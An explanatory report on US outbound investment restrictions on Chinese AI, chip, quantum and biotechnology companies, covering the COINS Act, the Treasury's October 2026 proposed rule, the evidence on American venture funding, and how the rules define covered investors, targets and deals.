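# US Limits on Investment in Chinese AI and Biotechnology

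## What outbound investment rules are and how the US programme arose

The United States prohibits its citizens, companies and investment funds from investing in certain Chinese technology companies, and requires them to report some other investments to the Treasury. The Treasury administers these restrictions through the Outbound Investment Security Program ("the programme"). The current regulations ("the current rule") took effect on 2 January 2025 and cover semiconductors, quantum technology and artificial intelligence. On 22 October 2026 the Treasury issued a draft replacement ("the proposed rule"), which is not yet binding. It would ban US investment in any Chinese company that develops an AI system and extend the programme to much of biotechnology.

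An outbound investment is money that a country's firms, funds or citizens put into companies or projects abroad. It can take several forms. A Californian venture capital fund that pays $5 million for a tenth of a start-up in Shenzhen has bought a venture stake. An American chip designer and a Chinese manufacturer that set up a jointly owned company have formed a joint venture. An American software firm that builds a new research laboratory in Shanghai has made a greenfield investment.

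The sums involved can be small. In July 2026 the Treasury fined an American company $200,000 for failing to report a subsidiary's $92,500 investment in a Chinese AI and robotics company, according to ABC News' *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026).

Much venture capital goes through funds run by managers, usually called general partners, who pick the companies, negotiate the terms and often sit on the boards. Limited partners, typically pension funds, universities and wealthy families, supply most of the capital and leave the choice of deals to the managers. An American university that invests in a fund with managers in Hong Kong can therefore own a small stake in a Chinese start-up without anyone at the university knowing the company exists. Any rule on outbound investment has to settle how far such a passive investor is responsible for what the managers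 buy.

### Two older systems and the gap between them

Before 2025, the US government had two main tools for keeping sensitive technology from foreign rivals. The first was the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign investments in the country one at a time. Most are mergers and acquisitions that could give a foreign buyer control of an American business. The president can block a deal that threatens national security.

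The second tool is export controls, which govern goods, software and technical knowledge sent abroad and are run mainly by the Commerce Department. An American firm may need a licence to ship an advanced chip to China or to hand over its design. The controls apply to the item or the knowledge being transferred, so they do not cover transfers of money.

If the Californian fund buys its stake in Shenzhen, and one of its partners joins the board and helps the company hire, CFIUS has no role because no foreigner is buying anything American. Export controls don't apply either unless a controlled item or controlled technical knowledge changes hands. Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official who oversees investment security, defended the programme in an interview for *US Treasury drops Venezuela from countries facing outbound US investment restrictions* (Shalal, 2026), arguing that the networks and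 supply chains that follow an investment would be hard to regulate through export controls. A 2020 executive order had closed a small part of this gap by creating a list of Chinese companies with military ties whose securities Americans may not buy, but it did not cover private stakes in companies that were not on the list.

### The provision that Congress dropped in 2018

Congress first tried to regulate outbound deals by expanding CFIUS's authority. In late 2017 Senators John Cornyn and Dianne Feinstein introduced the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA). The National Law Review quotes their argument that China got around CFIUS by pressuring American companies into joint ventures, obtaining their know-how and replicating it in China.

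The early bill would have let CFIUS review cases in which an American "critical technology company" contributed "both intellectual property and associated support" to a foreign person, through a joint venture or any other arrangement beyond an ordinary customer relationship. According to JD Supra, General Electric, IBM and other companies objected because they feared CFIUS would gain broad power to block investments abroad. Christopher Padilla, an IBM policy executive, told Congress that the bill could be "the most economically harmful imposition of unilateral trade restrictions" in decades. Cornyn answered on the Senate floor that export controls had inherent limitations and that the joint ventures were "essentially acquisitions by another name". BloombergQuint reported both statements.

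Congress dropped the outbound review that the companies had opposed. The Senate Banking Committee removed the joint-venture language and then approved the bill unanimously, which left such deals to export controls, according to American Action Forum's *The Current Status of Reforms to the Foreign Investment Review Process*. The House version lost its outbound provision too. FIRRMA became law in 2018 with stronger powers over inbound investment, and Congress tightened export controls on some emerging technologies instead. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) attributes the retreat to business pressure along with "other policy considerations".

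Even the original text would have left much of the gap open. It applied to technology companies that contributed intellectual property, so it would not have covered a venture fund that provided only cash and advice.

### Four designs and an executive order

Members of Congress kept returning to the subject, and the Congressional Research Service sorts their later bills into four designs:

- Notification (S. 2678): investors would tell the government about certain deals. The government learns where the money goes but stops none of it.
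- Sector bans (H.R. 6349): investors would have to stay out of whole fields of technology, whichever company was involved.
- Case-by-case review (H.R. 3136): officials would examine individual deals, broadly as CFIUS does for inbound ones, which earned the idea the nickname "reverse CFIUS".
- Sanctions on named firms (H.R. 760): the government would list companies, and Americans would have to avoid them. A list is easy for an investor to check, but it misses any company that officials have not yet found.

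President Joe Biden acted before Congress had chosen among these designs. His Executive Order 14105, of 9 August 2023, combined the first two. He directed the Treasury to prohibit investments in the technologies that posed an acute security risk and to require notification where the risk was lower. The programme therefore has two classes of transaction: prohibited transactions, which investors may not make, and notifiable transactions, which they may make but must report. The order covered semiconductors and microelectronics, quantum information technologies and AI, and it listed China, including Hong Kong and Macau, as the only "country of concern". Biden reasoned that China could exploit American capital and the help that comes with it.

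The order left out case-by-case review, so the Treasury does not clear deals in advance as CFIUS does. Investors must work out whether a deal is prohibited, notifiable or neither, and they bear the consequences if they get it wrong.

Biden relied on the legal authority of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. After declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat, a president can use the act to prohibit dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. According to HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026), the Treasury published draft regulations in June 2024 and final ones that October, and the final ones became the current rule in January 2025. The Treasury reports in the proposed rule, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), that it received roughly 100 notifications of semiconductor and AI investments in about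 21 months. The senders ranged from venture capital firms and investment banks to individual entrepreneurs.

President Donald Trump signed the America First Investment Policy memorandum on 21 February 2025, seven weeks after the current rule took effect. It directed officials to consider expanding his predecessor's programme with new or wider limits on investment in China in sectors that included biotechnology, hypersonics, aerospace and advanced manufacturing, according to A&O Shearman's *President Trump Announces America First Investment Policy*. It also named Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela as foreign adversaries along with China, as the Economic Policy Institute's *Presidential Memorandum on America First Investment Policy* notes. The memorandum changed no regulation, but the statute that Congress passed ten months later included the same six countries.

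### What the COINS Act changed

That statute is the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act of 2025 (COINS Act), which became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. Covington, a law firm, describes it as "locking in the core" of the current rule, and a comparison of the two mostly supports this. The Act covers nearly the same kinds of deal, but it changes the programme's legal basis, the countries and technologies covered, and the Treasury's discretion to go further.

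The programme's legal basis matters most for its survival. A national emergency lapses unless the president renews it every year, and a later president can revoke an executive order. Congress gave the programme its own statutory basis by adding a title to the Defense Production Act of 1950, a law on industry and national defence, and left the president's emergency powers intact. However, in the enacted text, which AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 8521* (2025) reproduces, the Treasury Secretary "may" prohibit investments but "shall" issue regulations that require notification. A future Secretary could therefore turn bans back into reporting duties through a new rulemaking, without asking Congress, but dropping the reporting duty altogether would take a new law.

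Congress set a 450-day deadline for the notification regulations, which falls on 13 March 2027. It also authorised up to $150 million for each of the first two fiscal years, though later spending bills may provide less.

The Act adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela to the countries covered. Covington expects little practical effect, since sanctions already keep American investment in those places to a minimum. The statute covers Venezuela only "under the regime of Nicolas Maduro Moros". US forces captured Maduro on 3 January 2026, sixteen days after the Act became law, and his vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took power as acting president, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Venezuela's Post-Maduro Political Transition and U.S. Policy* (2026). The Treasury concluded that Maduro's government "no longer exists" and that Rodríguez's does not meet the definition,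 so the proposed rule leaves Venezuela out. Shalal reports that the proposed rule could still apply to some investments in Venezuelan entities, though the Treasury did not elaborate. A Venezuelan company could be covered if, for instance, Chinese or Russian owners held at least half of it, because the statute applies to such companies anywhere in the world.

The Act names five technology sectors, two more than the executive order. It adds hypersonic systems, meaning craft that can travel at five times the speed of sound, and high-performance computing and supercomputing. The second addition is a smaller change, because the current rule already covers work on some very powerful supercomputers. Congress left the Treasury to set the technical thresholds in all five sectors.

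The Act also let the Treasury add sectors. To add one, the Secretary must consult congressional committees and take public comment, and the technology must enable a country of concern's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. The Treasury first used this power in the proposed rule, to add biotechnology, which the Act does not list.

Two smaller provisions resemble designs that Biden had not chosen. The first is a version of the sanctions approach. In a separate part of the Act, it lets the president bar Americans from buying significant amounts of shares or debt in Chinese companies with significant defence or surveillance operations. The second requires the regulations to give investors a confidential way to ask the Treasury whether the prohibition would cover a particular deal. The answer does not bind the Treasury, so this is well short of a reverse CFIUS, but Covington's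 clients had found the lack of such guidance the hardest part of complying with the current rule.

Section 8505, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Statutory Notes and Related Subsidiaries*, ends the Act on 18 December 2032, seven years after enactment, unless Congress extends it. If the Act lapses, the programme would again depend on emergency powers.

### The proposed rule of October 2026

The Treasury issued the proposed rule a month after Trump hosted Xi Jinping for a state visit in Washington, during a trade truce between the two countries. Specialists disagree about how much the rule changes. Wiley's *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026) describes "modest changes" to the technologies and countries within an existing framework. Reva Goujon and Juliana Bouchaud, in Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*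 (2026), see "uncharacteristically broad prohibitions" from an administration that has mostly been lenient on technology controls.

Wiley is right about the machinery, which would stay much as it is. For anyone who invests in Chinese AI, Rhodium's description fits better. The current rule sorts AI investments by the intended use of the system and by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training the model, and it lets some deals proceed once the investor reports them. The proposed rule would abolish that middle tier for AI, as WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) explains. (Its text calls AI systems "super intelligence" or SI systems, the administration's new name for the same thing.)

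The current rule stays in effect while the Treasury works on the final version, and the proposed rule would not apply retroactively. The table compares the two rules, with "Part" referring to a part of Title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

| | In force now: current rule (Part 850) | Only proposed: proposed rule (Part 851) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive Order 14105, under emergency powers | COINS Act, through the Defense Production Act |
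| Countries of concern | China, with Hong Kong and Macau | China, with Hong Kong and Macau; Cuba; Iran; North Korea; Russia |
| Sectors | Semiconductors and microelectronics; quantum; AI | The same three, plus high-performance computing and supercomputing; hypersonic systems; biotechnology |
| Companies that develop AI systems | Some investments prohibited, others notifiable | Investments prohibited for any AI system |
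| Biotechnology | Not a covered sector | Investments prohibited for listed activities |
| Timing | In effect since 2 January 2025 | Comments close 7 December 2026; final rule due by 13 March 2027 |

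## Why investment is treated as a security risk

The current rule and the proposed rule share one rationale. Biden set it out when he started the programme in 2023, and Congress and the Trump administration have since repeated most of it. It has four premises:

1. Certain technologies, AI among them, strengthen a rival state's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities.
2. What Chinese civilian companies develop reaches the Chinese state and its armed forces.
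3. American investors speed up that development, chiefly through "intangible benefits" such as advice, contacts and reputation, and less through cash.
4. American law left this kind of help largely unregulated.

Banning investment in a Chinese company does nothing for American security if the company's technology has no military value, never reaches the Chinese state, or would have advanced just as fast without American help.

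In Executive Order 14105, the White House's *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2023), Biden found that American investments "may accelerate and increase the success" of sensitive technologies in countries that develop them to counter the United States and its allies. He cited the advice, contacts and reputation that investors bring, as well as their money. Congress was blunter in the COINS Act's statement of purpose, in U.S. Congress' *Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security* (2025), which calls on the president to stop countries of concern from "exploiting United States capital". Congress mentioned only capital there, but it added human rights abuses to the list of harms.

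### Civilian technology with military uses

Biden said that advanced computing could, for example, help a rival build more sophisticated weapons and break codes. When the U.S. Department of the Treasury drafted the current rule, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), it also argued that private companies increasingly develop and finance the technology behind the next generation of military and intelligence systems. On that view, a rival's start-ups are also a security concern.

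Yet most work in AI and medicine, such as training a model to read X-rays or testing a cancer drug, has no military purpose. Ngor Luong, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared AI to electricity because it runs through every industry and is not a sector of its own. Luong was interviewed for *China AI startups draw early funding from U.S. investors*, a Nikkei Asia article republished by KrASIA. Armies also use electricity. If general usefulness were enough to make a technology sensitive, the same reasoning would justify a ban on investment in almost any modern industry.

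Defenders of the rules can answer that AI systems are unusually easy to repurpose. Luong (2024), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, pointed out that developers design most of them to be flexible, so that customers can adapt a trained model. A product's civilian use today is therefore weak evidence that its later uses will also be civilian. This argument is strong for large general-purpose models but weak for specialized software, such as a program that sorts parcels.

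The current rule's tests of intended use and training compute are meant to separate the two cases. The proposed rule would drop both tests. Rhodium Group interprets the change as recognition that the technology moves too fast for a single benchmark to identify advanced models. This explains why the Treasury would drop the compute threshold, but not why it would also drop the test of intended use. Rhodium says the proposed definition would cover agent software, industrial robots, autonomous vehicles and drones. Officials would therefore have to show that nearly every kind of AI is sensitive, a much broader claim than the one Biden made in 2023.

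### How civilian work reaches the state

Military-civil fusion is a Chinese government policy of sharing technology, research and talent between the civilian economy and the defence industry. Biden alluded to it in the order when he wrote that countries of concern "eliminate barriers" between the two. In its 2024 draft of the current rule, the Treasury warned that a government may direct companies to obtain a technology or may compel them to hand over what they have.

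A committee of the US House of Representatives went further. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *The CCP's Investors* (2024) concluded that, because of this policy, no technology company in China is truly private. ("CCP" stands for the Chinese Communist Party.)

Luong's testimony gives a more varied picture. The state can buy a stake in a company, subsidise it, sign contracts with it or simply announce which industries it favours, and companies differ in how many of these ties they have. Three makers of AI products illustrate the range:

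- Hikvision, which works on facial recognition, has a state shareholder. A subsidiary of China Electronics Technology, a state-owned group that supplies the military, owns 36% of it.
- iFlytek received $2.9 million from a government-backed venture fund in the city of Hefei.
- 4Paradigm is a military supplier. In 2020 the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, gave it a contract for software that supports decisions and helps people and machines work as a team. The company sells products that civilians can use too.

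A state group with a 36% stake in a company can influence what it works on next more than an army can by buying its software. The government also places some of its "state key laboratories" inside companies, where they link basic research to applications. In July 2022, companies such as iFlytek, Huawei and ZTE managed nearly 40% of the 469 laboratories that Luong could count.

The policy also works less smoothly than its name suggests. Luong reports corruption, waste and poor coordination in the public funds that steer private money into favoured industries, and many regions set up AI funds despite having few AI companies. The policy's existence shows what Beijing wants, but not whether a particular start-up has shared anything with the army.

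The committee's own cases vary just as much. At one end is Megvii, a facial-recognition company that earned roughly two-thirds of its revenue from Chinese surveillance projects in the year an American fund invested. At the other is Bochuang, which supplies smart farming equipment to cotton growers in Xinjiang. Among the ties that the committee lists for Bochuang are its founder's degrees from a university with defence links and a joint-venture partner whose subsidiary had bid for army contracts. (Its work in Xinjiang, where the United States bans cotton imports over forced labour, is a separate and more direct concern.)

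Supporters of broad rules reply that nobody can sort these companies in advance. A start-up raising its first money may have no customers, and its founders may not know who will buy the product in five years. Megvii's share prospectus described its technology as intended for "civil purposes", and the fund that invested cited that description when the committee questioned it. Congress made a similar argument in the COINS Act, referring to "countless known and unknown entities" in China.

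The reply is persuasive, but it applies equally to every Chinese company, so it supports a wide ban only if one accepts that the ban will cover many companies with no military ties. Luong recommended that the Treasury instead focus the programme carefully on AI for military purposes.

### What American investors add

The Treasury argued in its 2024 draft that American investments are "often more valuable than the capital alone". Both Biden and the Treasury said that these investments also bring standing and prominence, help with management, networks of investors and talent, access to markets, and easier access to further financing.

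These benefits matter most when a company is young. Suppose three engineers in Shenzhen have a promising chip design but no customers and no experience of running a business. A partner from a well-known American fund joins their board, tells them which product to build first, and introduces them to a manufacturing expert they could not have found themselves. Other investors can't judge the chip design, but they know the fund's name and take its investment as a sign of quality, so the company raises its next round on better terms. The chip may reach the market sooner as a result, even though the fund gave the company no blueprints.

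It is difficult to say how much sooner. Schneider and Hauser (2023) pose the question in the subtitle of *Outbound Investment Controls*: "How indispensable is US venture capital to Chinese firms in these sensitive sectors?" The two investigations that come closest to an answer both describe the years before the programme began.

#### The Georgetown count of deals

Emily Weinstein and Luong published the first study for CSET, the Georgetown centre, in February 2023. They searched Crunchbase, a commercial database of company financing, for investments in Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2021 and found 2,299 transactions worth $110 billion in total. American investors took part in 401 of them.

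| Chinese AI companies, 2015–2021 | Deals with an American investor | All deals |
|---|---|---|
| Number of deals | 401 (17%) | 2,299 |
| Money raised | $40.2 billion (37%) | $110 billion |
| American investors involved | 167 | |
| Companies that received money from these deals | 251 | |

The $40.2 billion is the full value of every deal that included an American investor, so it also includes any money that Chinese and other investors put into those deals. Weinstein and Luong did not know how much of it came from Americans. The Nikkei Asia article nonetheless reported that American investors had "funneled" more than $40 billion into the companies.

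A later figure deserves similar caution. CNAS's *A Call for Overdue Action to Rein In Outbound Investment* (2023) credits 243 American investors with $40.29 billion across 760 deals from 2015 to 2023. If it used the same counting method as the earlier tally, its 359 additional deals would total only about $90 million, which is hard to believe.

Chinese investors dominated the market. Of the deals without American investors, 92% involved only Chinese investors, and these accounted for at least 71% of the group's total value. American investors made 91% of their deals at the early, venture capital stage, when advice and reputation should matter most. Some were chipmakers' investment arms. South China Morning Post's *US investors poured billions into Chinese AI firms* reports 13 deals involving Qualcomm Ventures and 11 involving Intel Capital.

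The totals also imply that deals with an American investor averaged about $100 million, against $37 million for the rest. American backing may have helped companies raise more, but American funds may equally have picked companies that were already doing well, or joined only large rounds. The count is not enough to tell which explanation is right, because it doesn't show how similar companies fared without American investors.

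#### The congressional investigation of five funds

The House committee looked at fewer investors in much more detail. It obtained information from five American venture firms (GGV Capital, GSR Ventures, Qualcomm Ventures, Sequoia Capital and Walden International) and interviewed senior executives at several of them. In its announcement, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024) said it added Sequoia later and picked the other four because public data placed them among the leading American venture investors in Chinese AI. The five were therefore not chosen as a typical sample.

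The committee found at least $3 billion of investment in companies that it considered harmful. Of this, more than $1.9 billion went to AI companies:

| AI companies, by the committee's reason for concern | Investment |
|---|---|
| ByteDance, the owner of TikTok | $1.41 billion |
| Blacklisted by the US government for supporting the Chinese military | More than $190 million |
| Other companies that support the Chinese military | More than $140 million |
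| Blacklisted by the US government for human rights abuses | More than $130 million |
| Other companies tied to surveillance or forced labour | More than $20 million |

ByteDance alone accounts for about three-quarters of the AI total. The committee objected mainly to the company's role in propaganda and censorship and to the data it holds on Americans, though it also listed research links to universities that work with the military. The companies in the two military categories received about $330 million, or a sixth of the AI money. In semiconductors, the committee traced roughly $180 million of the more than $1 billion total to companies that directly or indirectly support the PLA. The committee therefore documented American investment in military suppliers, but much less than the headline figure suggests.

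The committee was right that five firms do not account for all American investment, so the true total is higher. However, some of the money it counted was not American. The five firms also managed funds in renminbi, the Chinese currency, and Sequoia said that its renminbi funds had no American limited partners. The committee included such funds because the same managers often ran both kinds of fund and gave the same help. Including them makes sense for tracing expertise, but it makes the total a poor measure of American capital.

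On expertise, the committee found four kinds of help, and its examples are concrete:

- **Expansion abroad.** One company in GGV's portfolio said that the firm's American partners took Chinese start-ups to Silicon Valley and introduced them there.
- **Management.** Lip-Bu Tan, Walden's founder, sat on the boards of the chipmaker SMIC and the equipment maker AMEC. He said he had advised AMEC on strategy and team building and had helped it develop customers.
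- **Recruitment.** Walden told the committee that it often helps its companies identify talent.
- **Credibility.** The committee cited research showing that companies with foreign venture backing are more likely to list on foreign markets and to work with prestigious law firms and banks.

Much of this evidence comes from the investors themselves, who had reason to exaggerate their usefulness to founders and play it down to a congressional committee. Walden told the committee that it could offer "general strategic advice", while Chinese-language descriptions of its work said that it "assists in technology transfer". The research on foreign backing has the same weakness as the Georgetown figures, since foreign funds may choose companies that were likely to list abroad anyway.

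#### Reputation and money

The two sets of evidence suggest that American investors mainly contribute reputation and contacts rather than cash. Weinstein told Nikkei Asia that Chinese AI companies would find the money with or without Americans, and that they wanted to be able to say that Intel had backed them. Luong testified that after Intel Capital invested in Easy Tech, a Chinese maker of AI chips, the company's profile rose and a state-backed venture firm in Zhuhai put in more money. If Luong is right about the cause, an American name helped attract Chinese government money. The American cash could be small compared with state funding. Walden invested about $52 million in SMIC, while the Chinese state has provided billions.

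Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, defended the proposed rule in an Associated Press story, arguing that capital can accelerate military-relevant capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can". The two investigations show that American funds offered useful help, that Chinese founders valued it, and that some of the companies supplied the army. But neither shows that Singleton's claim is true, because neither establishes how far behind those companies would be today without the American funds.

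The help was probably worth more in the past than it is now. The committee cites a 2021 study by Anton Malkin, which found that foreign funds first provided the money and skills that built China's venture industry, but that renminbi funds later came to hold the vast majority of the capital. GGV and Sequoia announced in 2023 that they would separate from their Chinese businesses, and the committee expected the splits to reduce the flow of American expertise. A ban in 2026 may therefore stop less help than the investigators found, and its effect would be smaller still if other investors replaced the Americans.

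### The gap in the law

The fourth premise is the easiest to defend, because neither CFIUS nor export controls cover a venture partner who advises a Shenzhen start-up on hiring. The committee found, for example, that Walden put $35 million into SJSemi, a semiconductor company affiliated with SMIC, after the US government had blacklisted it for supporting the Chinese military. The main blacklist for technology, the Commerce Department's Entity List, restricts what Americans may ship to a company but does not stop them from funding it.

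A gap of this kind does not by itself justify banning investment in whole sectors. In 2023, Weinstein and Luong proposed more modest steps: preventing investment in companies on the Entity List, extending an existing Treasury blacklist to private start-ups, and running a pilot programme to collect data on the investment flows that officials wanted to regulate but could not yet measure.

Blacklists tend to come too late to stop investment. Qualcomm Ventures invested $19 million in the facial-recognition company SenseTime in 2017 and 2018, and the US government first blacklisted SenseTime in 2019. Walden was still investing in Intellifusion, another facial-recognition company, in February 2020, four months before the Commerce Department listed it. By the time they were listed, both companies had the money and any advice that came with it. The best argument for the programme's design is that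 a sector ban would have applied from the start.

The case for gathering data first is harder to dismiss. The current rule partly addresses it by requiring investors to report certain AI deals, but the proposed rule would end that reporting. In biotechnology, Rhodium's analysts had expected the Treasury to start with reporting so that officials could learn where the risks lay. The Treasury instead proposed broad prohibitions, mostly without technical thresholds.

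### Three aims in one programme

Officials cite national security in pursuit of at least three goals. The narrowest is to deny China military capability. A wider one is to slow a competitor's industry, whether or not the military uses its products. The third is to keep American capital at home, or at least out of Chinese companies.

The House committee appealed to all three goals. It condemned investment in army suppliers, warned that funding Chinese developers of generative AI threatened "American leadership", and complained that American retirees' savings were flowing to blacklisted companies or their customers. *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* (Stan, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as wanting to stop adversaries "from using U.S. investment to develop critical technologies". His description of the proposed rule is broad enough to cover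 the first two goals.

The provisions are a better guide to the aims than the speeches are. The table sorts some of the provisions, using WilmerHale's description of the two rules.

| Provision | Which rule | Aim it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on some AI investments according to the system's end use | Current rule | Denying military capability |
| Ban on investment in companies that use biological systems to make restricted toxins or explosives | Proposed rule | Denying military capability |
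| Ban on otherwise notifiable deals with companies on the Pentagon's 1260H List of Chinese military companies | Proposed rule | Denying military capability |
| Ban on investment in the developer of any AI system | Proposed rule | Slowing a competitor's industry |
| Ban on investment in companies that use biological systems to make medicines or biofuels | Proposed rule | Slowing a competitor's industry |

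Officials could defend the bans on AI and medicines as security measures too, because an army can use a general-purpose model or a vaccine laboratory. But a rule aimed only at military capability would need some test of military relevance, and the proposed rule has none for AI. Its breadth makes more sense if the Treasury also wants to slow the growth of Chinese AI and biotechnology companies.

The current rule still lets Americans buy publicly traded Chinese shares, and it lets a limited partner put up to $2 million into a foreign fund that invests in covered companies, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Associated Press reports that the proposed rule would also exempt stock purchases and would apply only to investments above $50,000. These exceptions are reasonable if the harm comes from investors' advice and reputation, since a pension fund that buys shares on an exchange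 doesn't advise the company, but they are loopholes if the harm comes from capital. The Congressional Research Service has asked whether they let Americans contribute to military technology.

Under the current rule, Americans also may not "knowingly direct" a foreign fund into a deal that they could not lawfully make themselves. An American partner at a Singapore fund can break this rule even if the deal involves no American money. The provision follows directly from the theory that China gains expertise from American investors, and is hard to explain as a way to keep capital at home.

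Neither rule does much to advance the third aim. An American fund barred from investing in a robotics company in Shenzhen can put the same money into one in Paris, and the programme offers no incentive to invest in the United States.

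## Which investors and deals the rules reach, and how they are enforced

An American who wants to invest in a Chinese technology company does not apply to the Treasury for permission. The investor has to work out whether the programme covers the deal, which means answering five questions:

1. Is the investor a US person, or a foreign entity that a US person controls?
2. Does the target company have the required tie to a country of concern?
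3. Is the deal of a covered kind?
4. Did the investor know the relevant facts, or have reason to know them?
5. Does an exception apply?

The target's technology settles the rest. The rules cover a deal only if the company works in a listed technology, and the technology then determines whether the deal is prohibited or merely notifiable. (If the company is on certain government blacklists, a notifiable deal becomes a prohibited one.)

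### US persons and the foreign entities they control

The current rule defines a US person as a citizen, a permanent resident, an entity organised under US law, or anyone physically in the United States, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs explains. An American engineer who has lived in Shanghai for twenty years is therefore a US person, and so is a Chinese investor who closes a deal while visiting San Francisco. The COINS Act has essentially the same definition, which appears in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4589*.

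A subsidiary organised under foreign law is not a US person, so an American company could otherwise invest through a firm it set up in Hong Kong. The current rule prevents this by making US persons responsible for any "controlled foreign entity". Under the 2024 draft, a US person controls a foreign entity by holding more than half of its votes or by serving as its general partner or managing member, according to Paul, Weiss' *Treasury Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Restrict US Outbound Investment*.

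The American parent must report the entity's notifiable deals. It must also take "all reasonable steps" to stop the entity from making deals that would be prohibited for an American. To judge those steps, the Treasury considers whether the parent has a compliance agreement with the entity, uses its rights as a shareholder, trains the staff and tests its internal controls.

Ownership often runs through several companies, and the text of the current rule in WilmerHale (2024) sets out how to count it. Suppose an American company holds 60% of the votes in a Singapore firm, which holds 51% of the votes in a Chinese fund. The American company is the Singapore firm's parent, so the whole 51% counts as its own, and the fund is a controlled foreign entity. If the American company held only 40% of the votes in the Singapore firm, it would not be a parent. The percentages would then be multiplied, and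 the fund would not be a controlled foreign entity even if the Singapore firm owned all of it.

The ban on "knowingly directing" prohibited deals applies to Americans who work for foreign firms. Squire Patton Boggs notes that it covers anyone who has authority, alone or in a group, to make or substantially take part in the foreign firm's decisions and who uses that authority to approve the deal. Officers and directors automatically have such authority.

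Suppose an American partner at a Singapore venture firm with no American owners sits on the committee that approves investments, and a Shenzhen company that designs advanced AI chips asks for $3 million. The current rule prohibits American investment in advanced chip design, so she would break it by voting for the deal. She can step aside and let her colleagues decide.

If the Shenzhen company designs simple chips for washing machines, the deal is notifiable. Under the current rule, she may vote for it without reporting it to the Treasury. The proposed rule would require her to notify the Treasury herself, according to Rhodium Group. The change follows the COINS Act, under which knowingly directing a notifiable deal is itself a covered transaction.

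Rhodium expects the new duty to complicate how American executives recuse themselves. Currently, a foreign firm only has to keep its American partners out of prohibited deals. Under the proposed rule, those partners would also have to report some of the firm's other deals to the US government. Some firms may find it simpler to keep Americans out of all Chinese investments, or not to hire them for such work.

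### The target's tie to a country of concern

The current rule applies only if the target is a "covered foreign person". A company usually qualifies by being Chinese and working in a listed technology. It counts as Chinese if it is organised under Chinese law or has its headquarters or principal place of business in China.

A company also counts as Chinese if Chinese persons together hold at least 50% of its votes, its board's voting power or its equity, according to the regulatory text that CustomsMobile reproduces. Three Chinese investors who each owned 20% of a robotics start-up in Berlin would bring it within the rule. If the start-up owned half of a company in Vienna, that company would count as well.

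The rule has a further test for parent companies, because an investor could otherwise avoid it by buying into a foreign company that sits above the Chinese one. Imagine a Dutch holding company with Dutch shareholders and a stake in a Chinese AI developer. The holding company is covered if it has a board seat, shares or contractual control in the developer and more than half of any one of these amounts comes from or goes through it:

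- revenue
- net income
- capital expenditure
- operating expenses

If the Dutch company has stakes in several such Chinese companies, the investor adds up their percentages, so two developers that bring in 30% and 25% of its revenue are enough together. The sum leaves out any company that accounts for less than $50,000 a year and any stake that consists only of ordinary listed shares. The investor is supposed to use the latest audited accounts or, if those aren't available, unaudited accounts, then an independent appraisal, then a good-faith estimate.

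JD Supra's *FY 2026 NDAA Includes New Statutory Framework for Outbound Investment Restrictions* reads the COINS Act as replacing this financial test with one based on ownership. If the Dutch company had Dutch owners, it would fall outside the ownership test, however much it earned in China. But an American who bought its shares might still be making an indirect investment in the Chinese developer, which the Act also covers.

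In other respects the proposed rule would cover more companies. It would add any company under what the Act calls the "direction or control" of a Chinese person. Rhodium reports that this would include a company whose management a Chinese government body, company, citizen or permanent resident can direct through shares, by contract "or otherwise". For example, a company whose Chinese founder holds 30% of the shares and can choose the managers by contract would not meet the current 50% ownership test, but it could meet the proposed one.

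This test is harder for investors to apply, because they can read a share register but can't easily find out who has informal influence over a company's managers. On Rhodium's description, the test might even cover a start-up in Toronto if a Chinese citizen runs it and can direct its management. Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) predicted in January that the Treasury would not depart significantly from the existing regulations, but the proposed rule goes further on this point than Skadden expected.

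The proposed rule would also widen the definition of "principal place of business" to include where a company does most of its work, even if its official headquarters are elsewhere. A start-up registered in the Cayman Islands, with a head office in Singapore and nearly all its engineers in Shenzhen, would count as Chinese. Rhodium thinks the Treasury wants to avoid a repeat of its difficulties with Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that moved to Singapore. It adds that the change would cover many Chinese biotechnology firms registered in the Caymans.

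### Covered kinds of deal

The current rule covers six main kinds of transaction:

- buying shares, or a right to acquire shares later
- lending on terms that make the lender resemble an owner
- converting a right to shares into actual shares
- building a new operation or expanding an existing one
- entering a joint venture
- taking a limited partner's stake in a foreign fund that then makes a covered investment

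The Act has nearly the same list and explains what makes a lender resemble an owner, such as a share of the borrower's profits or the right to appoint directors. It covers joint ventures wherever they are, so an American chipmaker and a Chinese partner could not avoid it by building their factory in Malaysia. The Treasury can also add other kinds of deals after public comment.

A single convertible loan can produce two covered transactions. Suppose a Texan lends $400,000 to a Beijing start-up whose AI work puts it in the notifiable class, and the contract lets her exchange the debt for shares when the start-up next raises money. The current rule treats the loan as a "contingent equity interest" from the beginning, so she must report it within 30 days of closing. If she converts it a year later, the conversion is another covered transaction. An ordinary bank loan, which gives the lender only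 interest payments, would fall outside the rule.

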